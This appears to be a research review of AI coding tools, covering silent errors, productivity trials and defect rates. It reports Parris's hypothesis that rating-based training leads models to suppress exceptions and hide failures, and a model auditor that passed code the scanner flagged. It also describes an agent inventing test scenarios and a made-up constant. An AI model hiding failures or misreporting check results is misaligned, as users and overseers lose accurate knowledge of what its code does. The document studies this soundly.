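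Five earlier classifications, based on models' answers to set tasks, each contain only 19 to 30 per cent of the types and categories in the taxonomy by Tufano and colleagues, and 50 of its issue types appear in none of them. One of the 50 is the invented fixed value, like the false checksum, which a short self-contained exercise rarely calls for. Gao and colleagues also surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors the easiest to deal with. Respondents found it hard to diagnose misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, all of which can leave a program running normally.

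### The claim that AI code fails more quietly

Parris claims that AI-generated code fails silently more often than human code does because of how models are trained. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their output, and raters are likely to mark a program down more for crashing than for returning a slightly wrong answer. Over many rounds of training, models would learn to avoid crashes. The 1.0 in the currency example fits this theory, but it could also come from the wording of the request or from the many careless exception handlers in the public code that models learn from.

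To test the claim, Parris wrote AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit), a list of 15 checks for code that hides its own failures. A scanner runs 13 of them automatically. In the main comparison, he ran the scanner on 955 files from pull requests by AI agents and 955 files from human pull requests, matched by programming language and size, with at most four human files from any one project. The AI files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings each and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.8. The AI files had the higher rate in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The clearest difference was in exception handling, where the AI files had 263 failures and the human files had 185.

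This is reasonable evidence that agents' files contain more suppressed exceptions than comparable human files. It is weaker evidence of more silent errors, because each finding is only a pattern match. Catching an exception and carrying on is sometimes right, for example when a library's web page can't load a book's cover image. Parris assigned severity by rule of thumb and says a person has to review each finding. He derived the checks from faults he had seen in AI-assisted projects, so the scanner is better suited to finding faults typical of AI-assisted code than those typical of human code.

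The other checks give the claim less support. Human files did worse than AI files on unsupervised background tasks, with 96 failures to 80, and the two groups were about level on scattered fallbacks, ambiguous return values and overconfident output. If training had taught models to hide failure in general, AI files would probably have done worse on more of these checks. Parris concludes that the data don't support the strongest version of his hypothesis.

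The matching also does not account for what the programs do. If agents more often get tasks that involve networks and databases, where exceptions are common, their files will contain more exception handlers regardless of training. A single file can also greatly affect the results. In a pilot with 300 files on each side, the ratio was 1.32. The two sides were about level in Python, and in TypeScript the human files looked worse until Parris excluded one file that accounted for 22 of their 32 high-severity findings.

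Parris also had a language model carry out the audit. It reported far fewer problems than the scanner and passed two files on every check the scanner had failed them on. He takes this as a sign that models overlook the failures they tend to produce. But it could also mean that the scanner had flagged harmless code, and we can't tell which without a person's verdict on each finding. The proposed cause remains untested, and Parris suggests comparing a model before and after its training on human ratings. That would be a much better test than comparing files from different projects.

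AIRA's automatic checks also mainly cover the first of the five kinds of silent error. They would probably flag the currency function, but not an omitted requirement or the wrong library function. Parris leaves two checks to people, one of which is whether linked places still agree.

### A dormant fault at Microsoft

People also write code that hides failure, as the 231 high-severity findings in Parris's human files suggest. Eight of the 20 participants interviewed by Tufano and colleagues thought that many AI faults resembled human ones. Long testing doesn't rule out silent errors. On 12 November 2026 an outage cut many customers off from Microsoft 365, which includes the email service Exchange Online and the meeting program Teams. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

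In its final incident report, Microsoft (2026) attributed the outage to a latent defect in Windows, specific to a configuration of the gateway servers that carry Exchange Online's traffic. Three conditions together triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. According to Microsoft, the servers would normally have coped with all three.

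Microsoft's preliminary report traced the defect to a July update, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The update had passed its load tests, which simulate heavy traffic, and had run worldwide for more than three months. The defect forced tasks within a Windows process to queue for the same resource, and the queues were worse on newer machines with more processor cores. The load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores, so they missed the defect. A test on the newer hardware might have exposed it in July.

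Microsoft said the outage was not related to AI agents, as Associated Press' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026) reports. That statement does not establish who or what wrote the July update, so the case is better evidence about testing than about human programmers.

Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that the company's normal methods couldn't reverse the change quickly because the bug was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the affected Windows code's earlier behaviour. Meanwhile, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as they came back online.

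## How much AI tools speed up developers

Companies accept some risk of silent errors because they expect AI tools to make their developers faster. Measurements of the gain vary widely. In one experiment, developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, while in a study of GitHub activity, people who adopted the newest tools made almost three times as many commits. The tools improved a great deal between the two studies, but the researchers also measured different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed this research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 indicators of productivity and related outcomes. A study typically uses five of them.

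### Three measures of speed

Most of the figures measure how long a developer takes on a task, how many changes she makes, or how many releases reach users.

Time per task comes closest to the everyday meaning of speed. It leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the result, and it can hide a difference in quality if the faster version has fewer tests. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since cutting a task from ten hours to one matters little if nobody would have done it before.

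Researchers usually count changes per developer as commits or pull requests per week or month. Companies already keep these records, so a study can cover thousands of people. But a developer can submit the same work as one pull request or as three, and the count also rises when she works longer hours.

Releases are closer to what users receive. But a release can contain a single corrected character or a year's work, and its date may depend on a schedule unrelated to coding.

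The three measures can give different results even when all of them are accurate. If AI halves the library developer's time per task and she uses the time saved to make more fixes, her pull requests double. But if the library installs a new version on the first Monday of every month, the number of releases doesn't change.

### Autocomplete at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of the largest experiments on autocomplete, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave GitHub Copilot to a randomly chosen group of developers before the others. Microsoft began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers and Accenture in July 2023 with 320, while the manufacturer invited 3,054 people in random order in autumn 2023.

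Developers who used Copilot completed 26 per cent more tasks per week. The tasks are pull requests, so the figure measures changes per developer, not time per task. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 6 and 46 per cent.

One reason for the wide range is that many developers did not sign up for the tool. Two weeks into the Microsoft trial, only 8.5 per cent of those offered it had done so, and the share passed 40 per cent only after two reminder emails. Comparing the two groups directly would understate the effect on users, so Cui and colleagues in essence divided the difference in output by the difference in uptake. For example, if the group with access makes 10 per cent more pull requests and its uptake is 40 percentage points higher, the estimated effect on users is 25 per cent.

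| Company | Change in pull requests (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 17.9 | 18.7 |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54.0 | 42.6 |
| Combined | 26.1 | 10.3 |

Only Microsoft's result is clearly different from zero on its own. The combined figure gives more weight to the more precise estimates, so Microsoft accounts for almost two thirds of it. Accenture abandoned a further trial after layoffs affected 42 per cent of the participants. When Cui and colleagues included that trial's data, the combined effect fell to 21 per cent.

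Developers with Copilot also built their programs 38 per cent more often. That could mean they got more done, or that they went through more trial and error with suggestions they hadn't read closely. At Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17 per cent, which suggests trial and error, but at Microsoft it barely changed.

At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 39 per cent among newer developers and by 13 per cent among longer-serving ones, but the data were too noisy to rule out chance as the cause of this difference.

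### A slowdown among experienced maintainers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how long developers took to complete tasks on open-source projects they already maintained (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It paid 16 developers 150 dollars an hour. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code on average.

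Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other work their project needed, in tasks of up to about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, AI could not make developers look faster by leading them to split up their work or choose easier tasks. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were near the frontier then but are long obsolete now.

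The developers completed 246 tasks, and the tasks done with AI took 19 per cent longer. The unadjusted gap was 34 per cent, but random assignment had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues used the developers' own forecasts to correct for this.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's proposals, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

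Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five: developers expected too much of AI and so used it where it didn't help, they already knew the code, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the projects relied on unwritten knowledge. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. With so few participants, this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier formula. The time to write a change by hand, h, is short for someone who has spent years with a program. The time to check generated code, c, does not shrink as much, so the saving h − c can be negative.

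### One maintainer's month in the trial

One participant had led jsdom since 2012 and was its only active maintainer. The project reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. He spent 31 hours on the trial over several weekends in March and April 2025.

He was most surprised by how poorly the agent in Cursor fitted its work to the existing code. When he asked it for a large batch of tests, it missed conventions visible in neighbouring folders, such as linking each test to the issue it covers. It also invented test scenarios instead of reproducing the bug a user had reported. Much of this should have been routine, since the existing tests showed the correct form, but he still had to check every file. After he refined his instructions, the agent would write three or four good tests in a row and then go badly wrong, and he had to start a new session.

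The models' general knowledge also led to mistakes. One model kept adding a named constant for a new kind of style rule because older rules have such constants. The web standard defines no constant for the new rule, and the model had made up its value. He recognised the mistake because he knew the standard, but a newcomer to the project might well have accepted it.

On the tasks without AI, one developer wrote code he understood well, and one of those fixes took him six minutes instead of the 20 he had forecast. A test-writing task with AI took four hours and 20 minutes instead of the forecast one hour. He notes, though, that his forecasts were wrong in both directions with and without AI, and that the tests might have taken even longer by hand.

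His account helps explain the trial's result, but it describes only one kind of maintainer. Many people maintain programs someone else wrote, as at a bank whose COBOL programmers have retired. They have to work out what the code does before they can change it, and an AI that explains it may save them hours. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains in unfamiliar code and small new projects.

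### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they estimated the cut at 20 per cent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it took 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

Reduced effort may explain part of the gap. The jsdom maintainer found repetitive work more fun with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but he didn't think it was faster. Some other participants also said that AI made the work less tiring. This is valuable to developers, but it makes it harder for them to judge how long the work takes.

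In a later survey, between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimate for value was that their work had become 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

People can be right about how much AI speeds up individual tasks and still gain much less overall. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. If the chart is worth only as much to her as two hours of her usual work, she is ten times as fast on the task but has only doubled the value of that hour. People tend to shift towards tasks where AI saves the most time, and METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) argues that savings measured on their AI requests therefore overstate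 the savings on their work as a whole. Similarly, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats its estimates of the hours AI saves engineers as an upper bound because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

The answers to the survey's value question may also be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were presumably more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

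### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a similar design, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The interval in the first trial ran from 2 to 39 per cent more time.

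METR does not trust these figures, mainly because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too.

Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. A participant compared doing too much the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

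A made-up example shows how much the choice of tasks could matter. A developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the eight, her measured saving is 5 per cent, but across all ten it is 66 per cent. These numbers are deliberately extreme, and METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, which limits the bias.

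Two further problems arose during the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long the task had taken.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low and that AI most likely made developers faster by early 2026 than it had a year before. I find the direction convincing, but the size is much less certain because METR has to infer the missing gains from developers' expectations, which the first trial showed can be very wrong.

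### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

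The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The order seems to have had little immediate effect, and most of the growth came later, as people used the tools more.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect is an increase of about 18 per cent (26 divided by 22). Researchers from the same group had already used this method to find a short-lived gain in speed in open-source projects that adopted Cursor.

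By this measure, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use. At the level of use in April 2026, the main estimate is that output was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5 and 26 per cent, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use could be a result of high output as well as a cause, since people who ship more code have more chances to use the tools.

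There is little sign that developers raised the number of pull requests without doing more work, as staff may do once a company sets a target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting up work would have made it smaller. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for bug fixes rose by more than those for new features, which could mean developers were clearing old problems or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The data don't show which.

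After developers adopted AI, pull requests rose by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a rise too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This agrees with the METR trial and suggests smaller gains for maintenance, which mostly involves old code. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

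The load on each reviewer also roughly doubled, because the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. In the formula min(a, φh) from the first section, a, the amount of generated code, grew much faster than h, the hours available for review. The company dealt with the difference mostly by having AI tools review code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging.

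The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, rather than being assigned them at random. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. A developer who became more ambitious in the month she adopted AI would also make the tool look more effective than it is. Estimates of the average rise after adoption range from 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method, and the lowest are not clearly different from zero.

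The main estimate may also be too low, because it ignores every increase that reached all developers at the same time, and AI may have caused some of that increase, for instance through better models or review bots. He and colleagues therefore give only a range for the effect, from about 1.5 times if AI had no part in the shared increase to 2.09 times if AI caused all of it. They regard the company as close to a best case, since it had generous budgets, keen management and many new projects.

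### From code to releases

Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers to find out how much of the extra code AI tools produce ends up in finished software. To identify when each person adopted a tool, they used Microsoft's records of Copilot use and traces in public projects, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

The study matches someone who adopted an agent on 10 September 2025, for example, with a developer who opened a pull request on 10 September 2024 and had been about as active in the preceding 12 weeks. It then divides each person's weekly output by that person's own earlier average and subtracts the comparison developer's result from the adopter's. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation has faded.

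Going back a year avoids comparing adopters with people whose own AI use leaves no public trace. Requiring the comparison developer to have been active on the matching day addresses the fact that people often try new tools when they are busy. To test whether that was enough, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, while the estimated effect of Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at 23 per cent. Docker may make people more productive, so 23 per cent is a rough upper limit on the bias, well below the 109 per cent they found for interactive agents.

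The table gives the estimated percentage increase in each kind of output. Each column gives the additional effect of one generation of tools.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | Not measured |

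The estimated increases in commits, added together and rounded, are 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent with interactive agents as well, and 180 per cent when autonomous agents are also included. Releases rise by only about 30 per cent, but that total excludes autonomous agents because Demirer and colleagues could not isolate their effect on releases. The estimates also differ by tool, with releases rising by 29 per cent among Claude Code users but hardly at all among those who adopted Codex or GitHub's interactive agent.

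Demirer and colleagues and He and colleagues disagree on why the gains grow over time. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits fell at first, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that better models matter more than practice. At the software company, AI users did not gain measurably more than non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5, but the comparison was weak because very few developers were still working without AI by then. The GitHub evidence seems stronger to me, but a developer who gets a better model may also start using it more, and neither study can separate the two effects.

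### Why more code produces few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of work combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Someone has to turn lines of code into a working change, check it and decide when to release it. The gains depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines, while at high values plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

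A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows what this implies:

output = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is AI-assisted coding and H is human effort. The elasticity is 0.25, so the exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1.

| AI-assisted coding, X | Human effort, H | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
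| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

Doubling X raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent. As X grows, its term in the formula shrinks towards zero, so the term for human effort sets the limit. After X has doubled, another 10 per cent of coding adds about 1 per cent to output, whereas the same increase in human effort adds about 9 per cent. A manager in this position would gain more by freeing up reviewers' time than by buying more AI.

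The equal weights are an assumption made for the example. In the full model, the best fit gives a weight of 0.75 to the previous stage's output and 0.25 to human effort. At a single stage, doubling X would then raise output by 43 per cent, and unlimited X by 59 per cent. But the full model has five such stages between lines of code and releases, and each one absorbs some of the gain. If G is the output of one stage relative to its level before AI, the next stage's output G′ follows from

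1/G′³ = 0.75 × 1/G³ + 0.25

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 per cent, so G starts at 3.28. The formula then predicts increases of 54 per cent for files (51 measured), 30 for commits (36), 19 for pull requests (11), 13 for projects (14) and 9 for releases (10). Even an unlimited increase in lines of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent, because the first human stage already limits the gain.

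The close fit is less impressive than it looks because Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to match those same five numbers. They used only the autocomplete results and describe the model as highly stylised. Interactive agents increased files, commits and pull requests by far more than the formula predicts. This could be because agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The model also holds human effort constant, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing, which would raise the limit. If AI took over more of the review, the limit could rise much further.

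### What the GitHub figures leave out

The GitHub study covers only public projects, and most business software is private. Demirer and colleagues checked part of this gap using internal data from November 2025 on GitHub's own autonomous agent. Public traces identified 24 per cent of the agent's users, who did 73 per cent of their work with it in public. This supports the estimates for those developers, but it doesn't show whether the 76 per cent without public traces gain as much. A bank that has to approve every change in writing probably has more human stages than a hobby project.

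Developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, so adopters may differ from the comparison group in skill or enthusiasm despite being matched on past activity. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code may attract more sophisticated programmers. Because the comparison group comes from a year earlier, the estimated effect of AI also includes any general change in how people use GitHub between the two years.

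The percentages also count each developer equally, however much she produces. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 per cent, but total commits rise by only 11 per cent. Among users of interactive agents, commits rose by 217 per cent for the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent for the most active. The total amount of code therefore probably grew by much less than the headline figures.

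Releases are an imperfect measure of value. Demirer and colleagues could not measure software quality directly, so they also looked at how many people use new apps. The number of new apps per month in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and the share with fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The apps may be worse on average, or people may have no more time than before to try them.

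These numbers leave out most of what matters in maintenance. The app data count only new programs, whereas maintainers work on existing ones. If AI helps a team close a security hole before anyone exploits it, the most important result is that it prevents an attack, but the team may publish just one release that attracts no new users.

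## Whether AI-assisted code has more defects

AI tools increase the amount of code much more than the number of releases. More code normally brings more faults, so a rise in bug reports doesn't show that the code has become worse. For a fair comparison, researchers divide the number of faults by some measure of work, but the same team can appear to improve or decline depending on the measure they choose.

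### What each measure counts

Defect density is the number of recorded faults divided by the amount of code, usually in thousands of lines. It comes closest to describing the code itself, but it makes verbose code look better. If an assistant writes 100 lines where a careful developer would write 60, and each version contains one fault, the assistant's version has the lower density.

Faults per pull request measures what a reviewer has to deal with, but it rises when pull requests get longer. Faults per developer measures how much repair work a team creates, but it rises whenever people produce more. The change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a failure, such as one that forces the team to return to the previous version. It is the closest of the three to what users experience, although some failures come from wrong settings or overloaded servers and have little to do with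 the code.

Companies also grade faults by severity, from a misaligned button to lost customer data. Average severity can rise without any new severe faults. Suppose a program would have ten faults, two of them severe. If a better tool prevents four of the minor ones, the severe share rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

### Fewer faults per line, more faults in total

Suppose the ten developers who maintain the library's system start using AI and write twice as much code in a year. These invented numbers show how the measures can diverge:

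| Measure | Year before AI | Year with AI | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of new code | 50,000 | 100,000 | +100 |
| Pull requests | 500 | 800 | +60 |
| Releases | 50 | 60 | +20 |
| Recorded faults | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Faults per 1,000 lines | 2.0 | 1.5 | −25 |
| Faults per pull request | 0.20 | 0.19 | −6 |
| Faults per developer | 10 | 15 | +50 |
| Releases that cause a failure | 3 | 6 | +100 |
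| Change failure rate (%) | 6 | 10 | +67 |

The company that sells the assistant can truthfully say that defect density fell by a quarter, even though staff at the loans desk see the system break twice as often. The change failure rate rises because each release now contains 2.5 faults in about 1,670 new lines, up from two faults in 1,000.

To keep the total at 100 faults, the team would have had to halve its defect density. Whether the extra 50,000 lines justify 50 extra faults depends on what the code does. They may if readers use the new features every day, but probably don't if the assistant copied existing code into new places.

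If the share of faulty changes stays constant while the number of changes doubles, the number of failures also doubles. *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the company responded to such growth by reviewing its quality and reliability controls and changing its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases.

### When a fault enters the count

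All of these measures, like the counts by Tufano and colleagues, include only faults that somebody has found, so recorded rates understate the true rate, most of all for recent code.

This can also distort a comparison. Suppose handwritten code and the same amount of AI-assisted code each contain 100 faults. Within a year, people find 80 of the faults in the handwritten code but only 60 in the AI-assisted code, because more of those are silent. The records would contain 25 per cent fewer faults for the AI-assisted code, although the two are equally faulty. Parris found more suppressed exceptions in agents' files, which is some reason to expect a gap in this direction. A team that distrusts AI could produce the opposite distortion by checking AI-assisted code more closely than a colleague's handwritten code.

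Counting defects by the date they are reported is also misleading. If a team adopts an assistant in January, most of the faults that users report in February are in code from the previous year. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a case study of a company that gave its engineers regular feedback on their own defects, therefore dates each defect by the commit that introduced it. It also divides defects by completed tasks and by hours worked, so verbose code does not get a lower defect rate just by having more lines.

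Dating faults by commit favors recent code, because its faults have had less time to be found. A fair comparison would count only faults found within a fixed period after each commit, say six months. It would still miss errors that take longer to surface, such as an accounting program booking a euro invoice at the wrong exchange rate.

### The study at a Chinese car maker

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, analysed the internal development logs of a large Chinese car manufacturer that had adopted an assistant similar to GitHub Copilot. The assistant offered code autocomplete and a chat for developers' questions. The logs are valuable because they cover defects in the company's working software, whereas many other studies use programming exercises or automatic warnings.

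A comparison of the company's defects before and after adoption would credit the assistant with everything else that changed in the meantime, such as better testing. Zhang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design instead. Like He and colleagues' comparison of coworkers, it subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among adopters:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Suppose adopters of an AI assistant go from 4.0 faults per 1,000 lines before adoption to 3.6 after, while a comparison group goes from 5.0 to 4.5 over the same period. The adopters' defect density fell by 0.4 and the comparison group's by 0.5, so the estimated effect of the assistant is an increase of 0.1 faults per 1,000 lines, even though the adopters' own density fell by 10 per cent. The two groups can start at different levels because this method, difference-in-differences, uses only the changes.

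The method assumes that without the assistant both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by choosing a comparison group that resembles the adopters. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), for example, compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not, and finds a lasting rise in static-analysis warnings. Methods of this kind cannot fully rule out another change that affects only the adopters, such as a difficult new project that starts in the month they get the tool.

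The results at the car maker differed between the two functions of the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Defect density | Severity of defects |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption overall | No significant reduction | Higher |
| Chat | Higher | Higher |
| Code completion | Lower | Higher |

An increase in defect density from chat and a decrease from completion can cancel out in the average, so the overall result doesn't mean that the assistant had no effect.

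The severity results are harder to interpret. With chat, developers had more defects and worse ones on average, so the harm per line went up. With completion, they had fewer defects, but these were more severe on average. Completion might prevent trivial faults, such as a misspelt name, and leave the serious ones in place, as in the earlier example of a program with ten faults, in which case users are no worse off. Or it might add serious faults while removing a larger number of trivial ones. Distinguishing these cases requires the number of severe defects per 1,000 lines, not just average severity.

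### How far the car maker's results support the distinction

In these results, autocomplete has a better defect record than chat, as would be expected if routine code is safer than new logic. Autocomplete suggestions are often routine, while people are more likely to open a chat when they don't know how to proceed.

But Zhang and colleagues compared features of the assistant, and either feature can produce both routine code and new logic. Defects could have been more severe with completion because developers accepted a few lines of new logic as quickly as the routine lines around them. That is a guess, and testing it would require reading the defective lines.

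Several other things could produce the same pattern. The most obvious is that developers use chat for harder tasks. Suppose easy tasks lead to one fault per 1,000 lines and hard tasks to four, whichever tool a developer uses. If 80 per cent of the code written with completion is for easy tasks, that code averages 1.6 faults per 1,000 lines. If only 30 per cent of the code written with chat is for easy tasks, the average is 3.1. Chat then appears to produce almost twice as many faults per line, although the choice of tool has no effect.

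Cause and effect may also run the other way, since developers may open the chat because their code is already giving them trouble. Chat answers tend to be longer than autocomplete suggestions, and a developer who pastes in 60 lines may check each line less carefully. In that case the problem would be the amount of code accepted at once, and an equally long autocomplete suggestion would be just as risky.

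Defect density may also make code completion look better than it is, because completion adds routine lines, which rarely contain faults. Ten faults in 5,000 lines is a density of 2.0 per 1,000 lines. Adding 1,000 lines of boilerplate lowers the density to 1.67, although the program still has ten faults.

The difference-in-differences design does little to exclude these explanations, because it accounts for lasting differences between adopters and everyone else, while developers choose between chat and completion for each task. A stronger test would randomly assign tasks to the two functions, as METR did with AI and no AI. Alternatively, independent readers could label each change as routine or new logic before anyone knew whether it was faulty. The car maker's data make the distinction more plausible but don't confirm it. They also cover only completion and chat, so they provide little evidence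 about agents that write whole changes.

### Google's surveys of software teams

DORA, a Google Cloud research programme, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in companies adopting them.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA combined three answers into an AI adoption score: how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. It then estimated how outcomes differ between people with similar traits and working conditions but different scores.

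People with higher scores reported higher throughput, meaning that changes reached users faster and more often. They also reported more instability, which DORA measures by combining the change failure rate with the rework rate, the share of releases that were unplanned and made only because of an incident.

In 2024, DORA estimated that throughput fell by 1.5 per cent and instability rose by 7.2 per cent for every 25 per cent increase in AI adoption. The sizes of these effects can't be compared with those from 2025, because DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the 2025 results are standardised effects, which express each change in standard deviations from the average. The direction of the effects can be compared. Greater AI adoption was associated with lower throughput in 2024 but higher throughput in 2025, and with higher instability in both years.

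The surveys record people's impressions, which is a serious weakness because METR found that developers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. People who trust AI may also view their work more favorably, which could explain part of the higher throughput and code quality that heavier users reported. Such a bias can't easily explain why the same people reported more failed releases, so the instability result is more credible. It could still have another cause, for instance if teams under pressure to deliver both use more AI and release changes too early.

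Heavier users reported both better code and more failures, which seems odd. DORA suggests that AI helps mainly when developers are writing code, while the success of a release depends on the organisation's testing and processes. Another possibility is that AI-assisted code reads well but contains faults that appear only in use.

DORA found no sign that instability did less harm to product performance or added less to burnout among heavier AI users. It was testing the argument that failures matter less if AI lets a team fix them quickly.

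The 2025 survey is partly out of date because 61 per cent of its respondents never used AI in agent mode, where it works in the background without direct supervision.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) uses the 2025 survey and estimates the cost of what it calls the "instability tax". In its example, a company adopts AI and goes from 50 releases a year with a 5 per cent change failure rate to 56 releases with a 6 per cent rate. Each failure takes four hours to fix, and an hour of downtime costs $100,000.

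| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | 50 | 56 |
| Change failure rate (%) | 5 | 6 |
| Failures per year | 2.5 | 3.36 |
| Cost of downtime | $1,000,000 | $1,344,000 |

The six additional releases would have accounted for $120,000 of the extra $344,000 even at the old failure rate, and the higher rate accounts for the other $224,000. All the inputs are assumptions. The company in this example gains about $11 million from developers' time, which easily covers the cost of the failures, but the balance would be different for a company whose failures cost more or take days to find.

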